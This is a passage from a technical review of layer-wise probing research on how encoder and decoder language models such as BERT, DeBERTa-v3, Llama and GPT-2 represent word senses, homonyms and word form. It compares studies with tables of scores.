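Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, directly compared Llama 2's hidden states for a word in two sentences, using a task that asks whether the word has the same sense in both. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, give the peak as layers 6 to 8 of 32. Liu and colleagues report that in models trained on masked tokens, by contrast, the higher layers represent word meaning better.

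Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, measured this in four 12-layer encoders. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked tokens, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to detect tokens that another network has replaced. For each WordNet sense in SemCor, they averaged the hidden states of its training examples. They then gave each test word the sense with the closest average, choosing only among that word's senses, so recognising the word alone does not help. The table shows F1 scores in percent for senses with at least five examples.

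| | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 46.7 | 63.0 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 66.8 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 66.0 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 |

All four models reach at least 90% of their best score by layer 4, so the exact position of the peak matters less than the steep rise before it. Only DeBERTa-v3 has a large drop in score after its peak.

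A different score can move the peak. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models on homonyms, words with unrelated meanings such as "bank". They wrote S_same for the average similarity of two uses with the same meaning and S_cross for two uses with different meanings, both as angles in degrees. From each they subtracted a baseline B for randomly chosen words:

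D = (S_same − B_same) − (S_cross − B_cross)

By this measure, the 12-layer BERT separates English homonyms best at layer 7, not layer 10, and the 12-layer DeBERTa-v3 does so at layer 5. D depends on how far apart the meanings are on average, whereas Teglia and colleagues check only which sense is closest. Homonyms are also easier to tell apart than many of WordNet's finer senses.

Among decoders, Ma and colleagues found the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B in the first third of the network, which agrees with the result for Llama 2. The Qwen2.5 models peaked in the lower to middle layers, but the two largest GPT-2 models peaked at their last layers, 36 and 48. The researchers conclude that no relative depth is best for all models.

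Selecting a sense is unlikely to explain the rise in the WordNet distance scores, since the decoders were given nouns without context. In the 24-layer BERT, the tree is easiest to read at layer 6, but Ma and colleagues found homonyms best separated at layer 15. BERT can apparently place a noun roughly in the tree from the word alone and work out its exact sense later. The early peak that Vulić and colleagues found suggests the first step. The later peak in Aspillaga and colleagues' hypernym test, at layer 14, would fit the second, since the test required the right sense.

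### How long the word form stays readable

Two words can have similar hidden states because they share a meaning or because they share a form. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the two effects in nine models. They used 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and measured how similar the activity inside the feed-forward networks was for different pairs of words. They summarise the balance as

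R = (similarity of same word, different sense − similarity of different word, same sense) / (similarity of same word, same sense − similarity of different word, different sense)

R is positive if sharing a form makes two words more similar than sharing a meaning does. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average similarity across layers was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, which gives an R of 0.45. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers. R stayed above zero at every layer of all the models tested.

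Synonyms share a WordNet synset, so their tree distance is 0, while the two meanings of "bank" are in distant branches. Word form therefore conflicts with tree distance in every layer, and a distance probe has to filter it out. This may be fairly easy, because the effect of form is concentrated in few dimensions. In GPT-2 and Pythia 1B, removing 20 of these dimensions cut the gap between synonym pairs and same-word pairs by 37% to 51%.

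Probes mostly identify words less accurately in deeper layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* trained linear and non-linear probes to predict the lemma, or dictionary form, of words in 25 models. For English, the linear probe's accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and fell with depth in all model families. Accuracy in predicting inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, stayed at 0.9 or above in nearly all layers.

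However, the lemma probe may not measure what "walk" and "walked" have in common. Its accuracy was almost the same on random labels, so it may have done little more than memorise word forms. Its profile is better understood as a measure of how easily a probe can recognise a word form, and is therefore comparable to the profiles for token identity.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, probed hidden states for token identity in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to compare texts. Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then fell again near the output. Feucht and colleagues, however, found a smooth decline in Llama 2 7B when they tested ordinary text.

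The choice between linear and non-linear probes does not explain this disagreement. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found similar curves with both kinds, and Rizwan and Feucht both used linear probes. Their probes differ in how many weights they have to learn. Feucht and colleagues train a separate set of weights for each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, about 131 million in total, on 428,000 examples. This averages 13 examples per token, with far fewer for rare tokens. Rizwan and colleagues learn one map back to the model's own embeddings, which would need about 17 million weights for a hidden state of the same length. A token that is rare in the training data can still score well with this probe because its embedding is already known.

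The probes also ran on different models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* averages its main curves over groups of models, and this averaging could hide a dip in some models. Running both linear probes on the same model would show whether the return of token identity depends on the probe.

If token identity does return, it could be a cause of the late fall in the WordNet score, because differences in spelling would again account for more of the distance between hidden states. But a trained distance probe can ignore directions that reflect only spelling, so its score should be affected less than plain similarity.

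### The turn towards prediction

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that word identity becomes harder to recover in later layers because the model starts to represent its prediction of the next token. Liu and colleagues propose the same explanation for the decline in word meaning. If this is right, a decoder should lose information about the current word in its late layers as it forms this prediction. A masked encoder should keep that information to the end, because it predicts the token at the same position. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 only have to classify tokens as original or replaced, which requires comparing the word with its context but not identifying it in the output.

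Some results fit these expectations. In Feucht and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, the current token became harder to read as the next one became easier to read. Liu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 and read the hidden state of the last symbol, such as a punctuation mark, and found that performance improved steadily towards the output. The model has to gather the information it needs for its answer at that symbol, and a punctuation mark has no lexical meaning to lose.

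A broader comparison gives qualified support. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed five encoders and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. The probes predicted people's ratings or other word data, and their score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. If the best layers were spread evenly through the networks, 20% of them would be in the last fifth. The actual shares were:

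| Score | Decoders | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.5% | 29.7% |
| R² minus the score on shuffled labels | 0.9% | 7.4% |

The first score shows a clear loss of information near the output in decoders but not in encoders. The second shows some loss in encoders too, but subtracting the control can distort this comparison. The scores on shuffled labels were negative, down to −0.58, because the probes had fitted noise and did worse than guessing the average. Subtracting a negative score raises the result, so layers whose probes overfit more get a larger boost. The first score is therefore a better guide to how well new words can be predicted at each layer, and it supports the expected difference between encoders and decoders.

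*Model Internal Sleuthing* found that the lemma became harder to read in encoders than in decoders, although under this explanation a masked encoder should keep it. One reason may be that masked training scores predictions only at selected positions, so for most positions it doesn't directly require the last hidden state to identify the visible word. The encoders also included DeBERTa-v3, which has a different training task.

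Training to detect replaced tokens cannot alone explain DeBERTa-v3's decline. ELECTRA is trained on the same task, yet its score for word senses fell by only 3 points from its best layer to the last, compared with 16 points for DeBERTa-v3. The two models also differ in how their attention works and in how they share embeddings with the network that replaces tokens. Among decoders, the large GPT-2 models are a further exception because they separate homonyms best at the last layer.

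### Whether late layers lose the meaning

The score can fall without a loss of information. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measures the cosine distance between the hidden states of the same word in two sentences that call for different meanings. This distance is 0 when the two vectors have the same direction. The table covers only homonyms and gives averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

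| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

When the researchers converted each layer's hidden states directly into next-token probabilities, the two predictions moved further apart with depth and differed most in the late layers, even though the hidden states became more similar. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the distinction between the meanings but increasingly expresses it through its predictions.

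They tested this by swapping the word's hidden states between the two sentences. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence. This result is weaker than it looks, because the last hidden state at a position fully determines the next-token prediction there. Swapping it must therefore swap the prediction, whatever the difference between the two states represents.

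The sentences also differ in more than the meaning of the word. For example, Scott and colleagues compare "The bank of the river was muddy", where a decoder has seen only "The" before "bank", with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The next token could differ because of the grammar of the preceding words. Their control reorders the words of a sentence, which rules out an effect of word order alone but not of different surrounding words. Comparing two sentences in which "bank" has the same meaning, as Ma and colleagues do, would separate the effect of meaning from that of context.

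The experiment still shows that a few directions can determine the prediction even if they contribute little to the total distance. Information about a noun's WordNet class could therefore survive in the late layers while differences related to the next token make up more of the distance between nouns. A simple test would put every noun in a prompt after which the next token is nearly always the same, such as a closing quotation mark. If predictions cause the late fall, the fall should be smaller with this prompt.

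The long plateau in Llama 2 13B's WordNet score and several other results suggest that later layers keep a good deal of a word's meaning. When Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models words in sentences, their probes kept 80% to 90% of their best score through large parts of the network. With isolated words, the scores varied more between layers and peaked later. The WordNet scores for Pythia and Llama 2 came from isolated nouns, so they may rise and fall more than they would in normal text. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, the last layer was never the best, but R² in the last fifth of the decoders' layers was on average only 0.05 below its best value.

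Rizwan and colleagues tested hidden states on tasks such as classifying texts and finding relevant documents. They found that sentence meaning was usually easiest to use in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. On most tasks, performance dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered. These results count against the idea that the late layers of a decoder contain little besides the next token. They do not show that the class of each noun is also easiest to read late, since a sentence can be recognisable from its topic.

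Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separated the hidden states of words in six models into parts. They averaged the hidden states of each word i in each grammatical class c, such as "walk" as a verb, and wrote the average as

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what a word has in common across classes, β is what a class has in common across words, and γ is specific to each combination of word and class. The share of γ grew across the layers, so later layers do not reduce a word to a general word vector plus a class vector. But because the shares add up to 1, the share of γ can also grow when the other parts shrink. Its growth alone does not show that the hidden state contains more information about the word.
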